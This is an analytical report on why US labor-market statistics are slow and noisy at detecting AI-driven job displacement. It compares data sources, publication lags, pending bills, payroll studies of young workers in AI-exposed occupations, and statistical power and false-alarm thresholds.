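The best American data on individual careers come from unemployment insurance records. Employers report each worker's quarterly earnings to the state agency that runs the insurance. The states pass these wage records to the Census Bureau, which uses Social Security numbers to link each worker to successive employers. The linked records can show that someone left a bank, had no earnings for six months and then started at a hospital. They are the source of the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which Tucker and Meng and Chen used to study young workers, and of the Job-to-Job Flows.

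Beech puts the lag at four to six months, but it can be longer. The release for the third quarter of 2026 contained data only through 2025, so its newest figures were at least six months old. The records also don't include occupation, so they don't show whether a bank dismissed a teller or a programmer.

Business Employment Dynamics, the source of the quarterly job creation and destruction figures, covers nearly all private employers, so it has no sampling error. It contains no information on workers or occupations.

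Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics gives employment in hundreds of occupations by industry, but only as a headcount, so it doesn't show hires or departures. Beech gives its lag as about six months, though the Bureau has usually published each May's estimates the following spring. The estimates combine six rounds of data collection over three years, which makes them accurate for small occupations but slow to reflect sudden change, because most of the survey responses in the newest estimates are more than a year old.

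The Business Dynamics Statistics arrive last. In late 2026, researchers were still using the 2023 edition, which compares employment in March 2022 and March 2023. Fewer than four of those twelve months came after the release of ChatGPT. The data are valuable for studying the computing era and the long decline in job reallocation, but they contain almost nothing about generative AI.

### Nobody has joined the pieces

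The official source on AI adoption is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which the Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they use AI and whether they plan to. Since the answer is yes or no, a company where one manager drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated its call center. The Bureau's Annual Business Survey includes more detailed questions, but Beech notes that they change from one edition to the next. The 2023 edition included a question on whether new technology had changed the number or skills of a firm's workers, but did not separate AI from other kinds of automation.

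The next table shows which facts each source contains.

| Source | Employer | Individual workers | Occupation | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance claims | No | Yes | In some data | No |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Household survey | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey | Yes | No | No | No |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators and Job-to-Job Flows | Yes | Yes | No | No |
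| Business Employment Dynamics | Yes | No | No | No |
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Business Dynamics Statistics | Yes | No | No | No |

No dataset in the table records employer, occupation and AI use together, so researchers use exposure scores instead. The Census Bureau runs both the AI survey and the program that links workers to employers, but has not connected them, according to Beech. Connecting them would show whether firms that report using AI hire fewer people, but without occupation data it would not show which jobs those firms had stopped filling.

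Most of these scores rely on O*NET, a database that is updated slowly and averages only 71 observations per occupation. Some of its data are from 2006.

### One employer, traced through every source

Suppose a software company employs 400 people at one site, 120 of whom answer customers' questions. In January 2026 it installs an AI system that can handle most of those questions. On April 30 it dismisses 60 of the support staff and hires nobody to replace them. The table shows what each source would record and when the figure would appear, if the usual lags hold. The surveys would include the company or its former workers only if they were in the sample.

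| Source | What it would record | When the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| Online job postings | The company stops advertising support jobs | Within days, perhaps before January |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | The company uses AI | February 2026 |
| Unemployment insurance claims | Up to 60 new claims | May 2026 |
| Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey | 60 layoffs in the information industry | Early June 2026 |
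| Household survey | Unemployed former support workers | Early June 2026 |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators | 60 separations, and later any new jobs | November 2026 to March 2027 |
| Business Employment Dynamics | 60 jobs destroyed at a contracting establishment | Late January 2027 |
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics | 60 fewer support workers | Spring 2027, or as late as 2029 |
| Business Dynamics Statistics | 60 jobs destroyed at an older firm | End of 2029 at the earliest |

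The occupational survey has such a wide range because the Bureau contacts each establishment about once every three years. If an establishment answered in May 2025, the staffing it reported then could remain in the estimates until the spring of 2029.

By early December 2026, seven months after the layoffs, the public would have seen the faster surveys but not the official count of job destruction. The rows also cannot be combined, because one source covers the AI system, another the layoffs and a third the occupation, and the published data contain no identifier that links them.

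If the company had hired 60 engineers in the same quarter, its headcount would not have changed and Business Employment Dynamics would have recorded nothing. The turnover survey would have shown 60 layoffs and 60 hires in one industry, which could just as well be ordinary replacement. Only the occupational survey would have shown the shift from support workers to engineers.

Attrition would be even harder to identify. If three in ten support workers leave each year and the company replaces none of them, the team shrinks from 120 to 84 after one year and to 59 after two, without any layoffs. The turnover survey would record ordinary quits, few of the workers who left would qualify for unemployment insurance, and job destruction would average about eight a quarter. The clearest evidence would be that the company had stopped advertising support jobs.

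Many companies also buy customer support from a contractor. Then the software company would report that it uses AI and would lose no employees, while the call center that had done the work would cut 60 jobs and might not use AI itself. The call center might also be in another country. Linking a firm's AI use to its own payroll would miss these job losses, just as studies of adopters miss losses at their competitors.

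### Advance notice of layoffs

Notices filed under the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act can arrive before the job losses they report. The act requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or of a plant closing that eliminates 50 or more jobs. A mass layoff means at least 500 people at one site, or at least 50 if they make up a third or more of the workforce there.

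Whether a layoff appears in these records can depend on which building an employer's workers are in. The software company's 60 layoffs are 15 percent of its 400 workers at the site, so the law would not require a notice. If the 120 support workers had their own building, the same layoffs would be half the workers at that site, and the company would have to give notice by March 1, before any official statistic on the layoffs came out.

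Employers send the notices to state and local governments but not the federal government, so there is no official national file. Beech adds that the notices leave out remote workers, smaller employers and independent contractors. The notices also cover announced job cuts but not hiring, where most of the American evidence on AI has appeared so far. New York has included a question about automation on its notice form since March 2025, but employers rarely answered yes in the first year.

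### Payrolls, profiles and postings from private companies

Private data arrive sooner than official data and are often richer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, a payroll company, that show each worker's age, job title and employer every month. No official American source offers that combination. But the records cover only ADP's customers, which differ from other employers in size and industry, and outsiders can study individual records only with ADP's agreement. A firm that switches to another payroll provider disappears from the data as if it had closed, unless researchers restrict the sample to firms that stayed.

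Online profiles, such as those on LinkedIn, cover many more employers and go back decades, so they suit research on careers. But many people are slow to record that they have lost a job, so a recent fall in separations may only mean that people have not yet updated their profiles. Graduates and office workers are also more likely to have a profile than warehouse workers or, probably, the support staff in the example.

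Job postings are the fastest source. The National Labor Exchange, a database run by state workforce agencies and an employers' association, updates daily from company websites and state job banks, and researchers can get access to it. It leaves out jobs filled through referrals, internal promotion or word of mouth. Beech also cites a 2024 analysis in which 18 to 22 percent of online listings were ghost jobs, which companies advertise without intending to fill.

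Ghost jobs distort trends in postings only when their share changes. If employers advertise 100,000 jobs in each of two successive years and the share of ghost jobs rises from 20 to 30 percent, real openings fall from 80,000 to 70,000, or by an eighth, while the number of postings stays the same.

Private indicators can change a lot within a few months. Revelio Labs' monthly *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) put the gap in job postings between the most and least exposed occupations at 29 percent in its September edition, down from 40 percent in July. AI's effect on hiring is unlikely to have shrunk by a quarter in two months, so seasonal patterns, the mix of employers or the company's methods probably account for some of the change. Outsiders often cannot tell which, because firms that sell such data rarely publish in full how they clean and classify it.

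The tracker also estimates that 90 percent of the change in work activities over the past year took place within occupations. If that is roughly right, official counts of people by occupation miss most of the change in what people do at work. But the estimate depends on the company's own classification of activities, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that its data contain information the official figures lack.

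The closest American equivalent to the missing joined source is the Ramp study, which is also private. It measured adoption from dated purchases, which no federal survey does. But its firms all use one company's payment products, so they are far from representative of the more than six million American employers.

Surveys of workers also measure AI use. A group of universities runs the Real-Time Population Survey, which has included questions on generative AI at work since 2024. Estimates of the share of workers who used generative AI vary. EconoTimes cites about 45 percent from a May 2026 Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis paper and 40.5 percent from an August update by another tracker. Workers may not know which AI systems their employer has installed, such as one that screens customers' questions before they reach the support desk.

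### What linked registers allow

In Denmark, every resident has a personal identification number that appears in tax, education, benefit and employment records. Statistics Denmark replaces the number with an anonymous code and lets approved researchers join the records on its own servers. With employers' monthly reports, researchers could see the support team in the example shrink from 120 to 60. They could then see who found another job, in what occupation and at what pay, and who went back to school.

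The registers do not record AI use, so Humlum and Vestergaard measured it with surveys and linked the responses to the registers. Only about 22 percent of the people they invited completed the survey, but the registers cover everyone invited, so researchers can check how respondents differ from nonrespondents. Researchers using American surveys can rarely check this in such detail.

The Danish system is too slow to give early warning of AI's effects because each round of the survey takes months to design, collect and analyze. The registers record what employers report each month but not their reasons, so they cannot show whether a post is unfilled because of AI or because sales are weak. Denmark also has only about six million people, so an occupation that employs 100,000 Americans may employ only a couple of thousand people there.

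### Shrinking surveys

Response rates have fallen in the American surveys where better questions could be added. The share of eligible households answering the household survey fell from about 90 percent in the early 2010s to less than 70 percent in 2025. Only about a third of the employers in the turnover survey now respond.

Low response matters most for gross flows if people whose lives are changing are the hardest to reach. Suppose 70 of every 100 people answer the survey, and 2 percent of them have changed jobs, compared with 4 percent of the 30 who don't answer. The true rate is 2.6 percent, but the survey gives 2 percent. Statisticians adjust the results to match the population's age, sex and race, but this doesn't correct the error if job changers are less likely to answer than other people of the same age, sex and race.

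The Bureau of Labor Statistics also has a tight budget. In 2024 it planned to drop about 5,000 households from the household survey to save money, but reversed the decision after Congress provided extra funds. For fiscal year 2026, the administration proposed cutting the Bureau's budget by about 8 percent.

A letter published by Senator Mark Kelly's office (2026) asks congressional budget writers for $38 million for fiscal year 2027: $10 million to enlarge the household survey's sample, $20 million to modernize the survey and $8 million to improve the Census Bureau's AI questions for businesses.

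### Proposals for better data

In 2019 Congress directed the Bureau of Labor Statistics to plan how to collect data on automation and AI. According to Representative Tim Walberg's office, the resulting report found that policymakers lacked what they needed. A new wave of bills began in 2025. *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, counts six bills on AI and the labor market introduced in the year to March 2026. The table lists the main data proposals and their last reported status.

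| Proposal | What it would add | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Flows between occupations, AI questions in five surveys, AI statements in layoff notices, a research hub | None for the flows, the questions or the hub | Senate hearing, July 2026 |
| AWARE Act | Federal statistics on AI use at work | None stated | Passed a House committee, June 2026 |
| AI DATA Act | Quarterly AI questions for businesses for ten years, and a yearly report | No fixed amount | Introduced in the Senate, June 2026 |
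| New York reporting bill | Yearly company reports on AI and jobs | Fines for not reporting | Passed the legislature, unsigned in early September 2026 |
| Task force data partnership | Combined government, state, business and education data | None confirmed | Recommended, December 2026 |

None of the federal bills had become law as of the last report. Any not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

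The U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* comes closest to addressing gross flows. It would have the Census Bureau publish a trial series on moves between occupations for at least 15 occupations that AI might affect. The Bureau could build the series from federal records, private payroll data and state wage records that include job titles. The first figures would be due within 18 months, so if the bill became law in January 2027, they would be due by the middle of 2028. After that, the Bureau would have to cover only one quarter each year. If it judged the series impractical, it could publish a report on the obstacles instead. The requirement would expire after four years.

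The same bill would have agencies revise five surveys to ask what kind of AI is in use and how intensively people use it, instead of only yes-or-no questions about use. It authorizes $22 million over five years for workshops, expert staff, tests of AI's abilities and voluntary data sharing by companies. But it forbids extra funds for the survey questions and the occupational flows, the two parts most useful for detecting a change in the labor market. Agencies that can barely maintain their samples would have to pay for both from existing budgets.

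Its rule on layoff notices would require employers to state whether AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff and to estimate the share of job losses AI caused. GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. An honest personnel manager would often not know how much AI contributed, and companies have reasons to overstate or understate its role. The rule also applies only when the law already requires a notice, so it would not cover the 60 dismissals at the 400-person site or any job lost through attrition.

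The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Workforce Assessment and Research Enhancement (AWARE) Act* (2026) would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics 18 months to begin collecting statistics on AI use. A House committee approved it 19 to 14, according to the CHRO Association's *Newly Introduced Bill Would Expand Data Collection on AI Job Impacts*. The association, which represents heads of personnel departments, describes the bill as covering AI's effects on hiring, vacancies and wages, but those effects appear only in the bill's introductory findings. The binding text requires statistics on AI usage and leaves the rest to the Bureau.

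The AI DATA Act would put AI questions in the Business Trends and Outlook Survey every quarter for ten years and have two departments publish a yearly report combining data from several agencies, according to a summary from Senator Mark Kelly's office (2026). The legislation tracker PolicyRisk notes that the bill would authorize whatever sums are necessary but leave the spending to later decisions by Congress. Ten years of consistent questions would be valuable even without a link to employment records, because changing questions have made the present surveys hard to compare over time.

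In one of the smaller but most useful proposals, a group of senators asked the Labor Department to expand its turnover survey to cover the occupations and wages of people who are hired or who leave, according to Capitol Releases. The survey would then show hires and departures by occupation within about a month, sooner than under any proposal based on wage records, although a sample of 16,000 establishments would yield few cases for most occupations.

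Adding occupation to wage records would be slower but far more complete. Liya Palagashvili of George Mason University's Mercatus Center urged senators at a July 2026 hearing to make this change, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). She also called for linking businesses' survey answers on AI to their hiring and wages, and for a timely measure of new solo businesses. The first two changes would supply most of the data Denmark has. If both were in place and the software company were in the survey sample, a researcher could see within about nine months that the company used AI and had halved its support staff.

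A growing number of states already collect job titles, hours or work locations in their wage records, Beech reports. But national figures would need most large states to take part and to classify job titles the same way, and employers' titles are at least as inconsistent as the survey answers that cause errors in occupation codes. *Proactively Developing & Assisting the Workforce in the Age of AI* (Lee, Soroushian and colleagues, 2025) proposes improving the official list of occupations too, and collecting new data that would follow individual workers over many years.

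The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the Labor Department to create a research hub to study AI's effects on workers, according to GovAI's *Understanding AI’s Labor Market Impacts*. The hub was still only a plan in August 2026, by Beech's account. It could bring together analysts from several agencies and publish regular findings, but it would use the same unlinked sources unless the agencies also changed what they collect.

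In June 2026, both houses of the New York legislature passed a bill that would require yearly reports from businesses with more than 50 employees (*Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, Post-Journal, 2026). The reports would have to cover changes that businesses attribute to AI, including layoffs, reduced hours, new hires and unfilled posts, according to 林's summary for Taiwanese companies, *紐約州兩項AI法案將生效 企業恐面臨生成式AI與勞工報告新規* (2026). The governor had not signed the bill as of September 4 (*New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation*, 2026).

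Counting unfilled posts would be an advance, because no other proposal here asks employers directly about attrition. But reports would be due each March 1, so a post that a company left empty in January 2027 might not enter the state's figures until spring 2028. The answers would also depend on companies' own judgment of what AI had caused. Companies could be fined up to $500 a day for failing to report, but there would be no obvious way to check a report that attributed nothing to AI.

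## Which series showed a change first, and how small a change they can detect

A net employment series first drew wide attention to young workers in AI-exposed jobs. On August 26, TIME (2025) reported that economists had found AI harming the labor market for young people. The finding came from the first version of the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which counted employees in narrow groups defined by age and occupation.

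### Employment counted by age and occupation

ADP processes payrolls for employers of more than 26 million Americans. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the firms that used ADP in every month from January 2021, which employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. They sorted occupations into fifths by AI exposure and counted the workers of each age group in each fifth every month. About 30 percent of the records lacked a job title, and they filled in missing titles where they could from the same worker's other records.

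The table gives the change in employment from November 2022 to June 2026, from the August 2026 version.

| Group | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| Most exposed fifth of occupations, all ages | +4% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, other three fifths | +10% |

The headline figure of 19 percent comes from the last two rows. Employment of young people in exposed occupations is at 89 percent of its starting level, while their peers' is at 110 percent, so employment in the exposed group is 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace (89 ÷ 110 = 0.81). The first two rows are the evidence against economy-wide displacement. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large loss among them barely affects the total.

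The gap has grown more slowly than the headline figures suggest. The first version reported a relative decline of 13 percent and the next one 16 percent, both from regressions that adjusted for shocks to each firm. The 19 percent figure comes from a simpler comparison without that adjustment. By that measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and widened by four points over the next eleven months.

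Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the same payroll records to measure hires and separations. They counted a hire when a worker appeared at a firm where they had not been the month before, and a separation when a worker who had been there the month before was gone. Separation rates fell at least as much for young people in the most exposed occupations as for those in the least exposed. Hiring rates diverged after 2022, so slower hiring explains the employment gap. But each hiring rate covers twelve months of hires, so a break in January 2023 would not have shown up fully until the end of that year. Base pay hardly diverged between exposed and other occupations, although ADP's figures leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid office jobs.

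### How far the payroll result generalizes

The objections about interest rates, education and the decline before ChatGPT are about what caused the gap. Others are about whether the gap is as large nationally as it is in the sample.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their payroll data with the American Community Survey, a large yearly household survey by the Census Bureau. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell 13.2 points behind the least exposed fifth in the payroll data and 2.2 points behind in the survey. The survey estimate has a 95 percent confidence interval from a 5.5-point shortfall to a 1.1-point lead. The two sources gave similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differed most in education, health care and public administration, where the survey showed exposed young workers doing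 much better than others.

Part of the discrepancy may come from the survey's population weights, which the Census Bureau revised in 2024. Without the weights, the survey's gap roughly doubles, to 4.7 points. Part may also come from the sample used by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which overrepresents large firms, manufacturing and exposed occupations. Young people who leave that sample may have found work at firms outside it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that the size of the gap appears specific to their sample, though its direction is consistent elsewhere.

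They also report that their estimates with firm-level controls changed when they improved their occupation matching. Under the August 2025 sample rules, the estimated decline in the most exposed fifth is about 5 percent in the new data, compared with about 11 percent originally, and is not statistically significant. The decline in the second most exposed fifth remained, at about 12 percent.

Remote work is another possible explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online profiles, found that the link between AI exposure and fewer junior hires largely disappears once they account for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same specification on ADP payroll records, the AI effect remained but the remote-work effect disappeared. Since the method was the same, the difference probably comes from the samples or from how each study defines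 a junior worker. The payroll study is strong evidence that fewer young people work in AI-exposed office jobs at ADP's customers, but much weaker evidence of how many jobs the whole country has lost.

### When each series could have been read

A series can change long before anyone looks at it, so the table lists separately when the change begins in the data, when an analyst could first have seen it given publication lags and averaging, and when researchers published the result.

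| Series | Type | Change begins | Could be read from | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hires aged 22–24 in exposed industries, Census records | Flow | Early 2023 | Second half of 2023 | April 2026 |
| Junior hires at firms that adopt AI, résumés | Flow | Early 2023 | Unclear, because people update profiles late | 2025 |
| Job finding by unemployed people from exposed work, household survey | Flow | 2023 | About 2024 | July 2026 |
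| Employment aged 22–25 in exposed occupations, ADP | Net | 2023, clear in 2024 | 2024 | August 2025 |
| Job starts aged 22–25 in exposed occupations, household survey | Flow | 2024 | 2024 | March 2026 |
| Employment aged 22–25 in exposed occupations, household survey | Net | Second half of 2025 | Early 2026 | 2026 |
| Job creation and destruction in exposed industries | Flow | No change by March 2026 | Not applicable | November 2026 |

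Hires changed first. In the Census records that Tucker used for *You're (not) Hired*, young people's hires in exposed industries dropped as soon as ChatGPT appeared, perhaps a year before the payroll gap became statistically clear in estimates with firm-level controls. The Census Bureau would have released the early 2023 figures later that year, but an analyst reading them then would have had little reason to blame AI, since interest rates had just risen and hardly any employer had installed a language model. The drop became notable only after employment had also fallen and the economy had not recovered in the usual way.

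The payroll result led researchers to search other data. For the Dallas Fed, Atkinson and Yamco found in the household survey that the employment share of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell from 16.4 percent in November 2022 to 15.5 percent in September 2025. Layoffs and job finding by unemployed people did not explain the decline. Anthropic's job-start series, which also includes people coming from outside the labor force, showed a break. The monthly rate at which young people started jobs in unexposed occupations held at about 2 percent, while the rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point.

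Several flows showed no change at the time, or showed one late. In the same month as the payroll study, the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, reported that the most exposed workers were the least likely to leave the labor force within a year, and that their exit rate had been roughly flat since 2022 (EIG 2025). A year later, Borovickova and Macaluso (2026), in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, found that job finding had fallen more among highly exposed workers. The fall was largest among people with stable employment histories, who had seldom needed to look for work.

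### Hires and headcount in the same records

When series come from different sources, differences between them can reflect the samples as well as the measures. Meng and Chen avoid this problem in their study of young workers by using Census records for both employment and hires. For each measure, they calculate a triple difference between young and older workers in exposed and other industries.

| Period, relative to late 2021 to late 2022 | Employment | Hires still employed at quarter's end |
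|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 to mid-2025 | −7.6% (2.9) | −0.9% (2.0) |
| Second half of 2025 (hires: third quarter only) | −15.6% (4.3) | −4.1% (3.6) |

The gap is large in the net figure and almost zero in the flow. Hiring of young people may still have fallen, because this comparison subtracts any fall that older workers shared.

Suppose an industry has 100 young workers and hires 25 a quarter, and has 100 older workers and hires eight a quarter. Departures initially match hires in both groups. A slump then cuts all hiring by 10 percent. The percentage fall in hires is the same for both age groups, but after a year young employment is down 6.8 percent and older employment only 2.8 percent. Young employment falls more because 25 percent of young workers leave each quarter and need replacing, compared with 8 percent of older workers.

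This makes the finely broken-down net figure more sensitive than the comparison of hires but also less specific, because an ordinary slump confined to exposed industries would produce the same gap. That could partly explain why the recent gap resembles those after earlier recessions.

### The smallest detectable effect

Finding no change in a series is informative only if the series could have shown one. Statisticians measure this by power, the chance that a test will detect an effect of a given size.

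The exact threshold for significance at the 5 percent level is 1.96 standard errors. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate would fall short about half the time. For the estimate to clear the line in 80 percent of samples, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The minimum detectable effect with 80 percent power is therefore:

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

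| Comparison | Estimate | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses at existing establishments, per standard deviation of exposure | 1.1 points | 1.9 | 5.3 points |
| Young people's relative hires, Census records, to mid-2025 | −0.9% | 2.0 | 5.6% |
| Young people's relative employment, Census records, to mid-2025 | −7.6% | 2.9 | 8.1% |
| Young people's relative employment, household survey, to mid-2025 | −1.8% | 4.0 | 11.3% |
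| Young people in the most against the least exposed fifth, ADP, to June 2026 | −17.9 points | 3.6 | 10.1 points |

Existing establishments lost 13.6 percent of their jobs on average. Esposito and Zhang's test could reliably detect a difference between industries only if it was at least about 5.3 points, or nearly two fifths of that loss. If the true difference is 1.1 points, the test had about a 9 percent chance of detecting it. Reliably detecting a difference that small would require a standard error of 0.39. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, that would take more than twenty times as many independent industries as the 72 they had.

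Many early studies found no change because the household survey could easily miss a moderate decline. Up to mid-2025, it could reliably detect a relative fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations only if that fall was about 11 percent or more.

The first significant change found by a low-powered study of a noisy series is also likely to overstate the true change, even when the change is real. Anthropic's estimate of a 14 percent fall in young people's job starts was barely significant, which implies a standard error of about 7 percentage points and a minimum detectable effect of about 20 percent. If the true fall were 10 percent, only estimates of nearly 14 percent or more would have been significant, and these would have overstated the fall by more than a third.

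### What the null results leave open

Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, ask how much job loss could have been missed by the studies that found none. They compare those studies with a benchmark called full conversion, in which employers use all the hours AI saves to cut employment and none to produce more.

The benchmark comes from worker surveys. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans spent 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their work hours using generative AI and reported saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. Each hour of use saved roughly a third of an hour. Meng and Chen then assume that employment in an occupation responds as follows:

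change in log employment = −q × (share of the occupation's hours spent with AI)

The variable q is the employment lost per unit of AI time. Under full conversion, when all the time saved becomes lost employment, q equals the time saved per hour of use, which is 0.36 over the dates used for the comparison with the Yale Budget Lab's data. If people in an occupation spend 10 percent of their hours with AI, full conversion would reduce jobs in that occupation by about 3.6 percent.

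Meng and Chen re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison from the household survey and found that employment in exposed occupations had risen slightly relative to others. The 95 percent confidence interval for q ran from −0.58 to 0.39, where a negative value would mean that AI adds jobs. If every saved hour had become lost work (full conversion), q would be 0.36, so the data can't rule that out. A second comparison, based on a study by Bharat Chandar, can't rule it out either, because its upper bound is 0.45 and full conversion would be 0.35. In a third, which uses the government's yearly count of jobs by occupation, the standard error would have to fall by 51 to 64 percent before a finding of no effect could rule out full conversion.

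These bounds depend on strong assumptions. Meng and Chen assume that q is the same in every occupation, that AI hours rise in proportion to exposure, and that other trends in employment are unrelated to exposure. If AI hours rose about 10 percent more steeply with exposure than they assume, the Budget Lab comparison would be just enough to rule out full conversion. Across 22 broad occupational groups, hours appear to rise less steeply than that, which would make full conversion harder to rule out, but the estimate is rough. Workers who lose exposed jobs and take unexposed ones would also distort the comparison, because each one is subtracted from one group and added to the other.

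Meng and Chen chose many of these settings after seeing their main results. One version, which removes the 2015 to 2019 trend, excluded full conversion when they simulated its margin of error with 499 random draws. With nearly two million draws, the upper bound was 0.38 and the version no longer excluded full conversion. Because that bound is so close to the benchmark, the result is best read as narrowly failing to exclude full conversion. Under these assumptions, displacement far beyond the time workers report saving looks unlikely, but displacement equal to all of that time remains possible.

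Unemployment is an even weaker test of gradual displacement. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that their Anthropic study could detect a rise of about one percentage point in exposed workers' unemployment relative to unexposed workers. They note that it would catch a white-collar version of the 2007–09 recession, with unemployment in the most exposed quarter of the workforce doubling from 3 to 6 percent. It would probably miss a slow change, because people do not stay unemployed for long. In the rates Meng and Chen use, a quarter of displaced workers become unemployed, and 45 percent of unemployed people leave unemployment each month. At those rates, if a group lost 1 percent of its original jobs every month, its unemployment would rise by about 0.6 points and then level off. After 39 months, the group would have lost 39 percent of its jobs, and the rise in unemployment would still be below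 the one-point threshold.

### False alarms

A lower alarm threshold would catch smaller changes but also produce more false alarms. The Sahm rule, for example, signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises at least half a percentage point above its lowest value in the previous twelve months. In July 2024 the average reached 4.13 percent, up from a low of 3.60 percent a year earlier, which triggered the rule. No recession followed. Much of the rise came from new entrants to the labor force, many of them immigrants, who were still looking for work. Layoffs stayed low, so checking the flows could have shown that unemployment was rising for an unusual reason.

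The Sahm rule uses only one series and had an excellent record before 2024. Watching many series makes a false alarm much more likely. If twelve independent indicators each have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent. Real economic series move together, which lowers this chance somewhat, but testing them again with every release raises it.

Requiring stronger evidence from each series would limit false alarms but make small changes harder to detect. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 percent across twelve independent series, each estimate would have to be at least 2.86 standard errors from zero. The minimum detectable effect would then rise from 2.8 to 3.7 standard errors, or from 5.3 to 7 points for losses at existing establishments.

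The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks twelve indicators chosen to reveal explosive growth driven by AI. As of May 2026, the lab saw no evidence of transformation in seven, mild evidence in three and strong evidence in two, and judged that together they were not decisive. One of the two strong indicators is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital. The lab describes that share as continuing a long-running rise, so an indicator of this kind could have looked strong before generative AI existed. More data would not remove such a false alarm, because it would come from a long-running trend rather than from chance. The remedy is to test each indicator on earlier decades and discard or adjust those that would have signaled an AI transformation then.

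Meng and Chen ran a test of this kind by comparing the recent period with three-year windows from ordinary times. The recent employment gap among young workers lies far outside its usual range. They also tracked a pure flow measure, the contribution of separations to the gap minus the contribution of hires. Its recent value of −0.14 falls within the range of −0.30 to +0.27 from the same windows.

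### A simple alarm rule

The time until an alarm can be written as a sum:

months to alarm = months until the effect exceeds the noise + publication lag

An effect counts as detectable here if it is at least 2.8 standard errors, which gives the series an 80 percent chance of showing it. The example below uses real margins of error and a hypothetical shock. Normally, 25 percent of young workers in exposed industries leave each quarter, and employers replace them. In the sudden case, hiring falls by 20 percent at once and stays at that level. In the slow case, hiring falls each quarter by 1.5 percent of its original level.

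Hires in a single quarter are very noisy. In Meng and Chen's figures for people aged 22 to 24, the standard error is 8.9 percent, so only a fall of about 25 percent would be reliably detectable. Averaging hires over four quarters reduces the standard error to 4.9 percent and the detectable fall to 14 percent, but the average takes a year to fully reflect a change. The table uses this average for hires. The lag is about a month for ADP and typically six months for the Census records. The last two rows describe improvements that do not yet exist.

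| Series | Detectable fall | Lag | Sudden case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, ADP | 10% | 1 month | 8 + 1 = 9 months | 29 + 1 = 30 months |
| Hires, Census records | 14% | 6 months | 9 + 6 = 15 months | 33 + 6 = 39 months |
| Employment, Census records | 14% | 6 months | 15 + 6 = 21 months | 39 + 6 = 45 months |
| Hires, published within a month | 14% | 1 month | 9 + 1 = 10 months | 33 + 1 = 34 months |
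| Hires, with half the noise | 7% | 6 months | 6 + 6 = 12 months | 21 + 6 = 27 months |

In the Census records, hires showed a change six months before employment in both cases, which is the lead a flow should in theory have over the stock it feeds. ADP's employment count showed a change before either of them because it is available sooner and has a smaller margin of error. However, ADP's sample is unrepresentative, so an early signal from it might not apply to the whole country.

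Faster publication speeds up detection by five months whether the shock is sudden or slow. Halving the noise speeds it up by three months for a sudden shock and twelve for a slow one, because a gradual effect stays just below the detection threshold for a long time. A statistical agency that expects AI to spread over several years would therefore detect the change sooner with a larger sample than with an earlier release date.

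The size of the shock matters more than either. If hiring fell by 20 percent and then recovered after six months, none of the existing series in the table would give a reliable alarm. The sudden shock in Esposito and Zhang's model is large enough that nobody would need gross flows to notice it. The dip of 0.23 percent in their seven-year version is too small to trigger any plausible alarm on total payrolls. The detailed series would show it only if the losses were concentrated in groups that somebody was already counting.
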